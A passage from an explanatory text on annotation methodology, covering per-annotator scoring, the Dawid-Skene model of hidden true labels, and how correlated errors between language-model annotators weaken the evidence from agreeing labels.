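Computing separate scores against each annotator's labels is most useful when the annotators disagree about a definition. If B has the higher F1 on slips against either expert's labels, the ranking doesn't depend on which expert is right. If the ranking changes, the evaluator has to decide which definition suits the purpose of the test. Cai and colleagues could check this way whether DECOR's lead of 0.004 holds under both experts' original labels.

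The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described the best-known model of a hidden true label in 1979. It starts with a rough estimate of the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator confuses each pair of labels and uses those rates to recalculate the probability of every label on every turn, repeating both steps until the results settle. Unlike a majority vote, it gives reliable annotators more weight, but 20 slips provide little evidence about who is reliable on that label.

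The assumption of independent errors is even more important. Suppose 2% of turns are slips, and each of three annotators marks 80% of slips and 1% of other turns. If only two of the three mark a turn as a slip and their errors are independent, there is a 96% probability that the turn is a slip. If those two are copies of the same language model and always give the same answer, the second mark adds no evidence, and the probability is 25%. Calderon and colleagues' simulations also assume independent errors, so they do not show how the Alternative Annotator Test performs when people and models misread the same turns.
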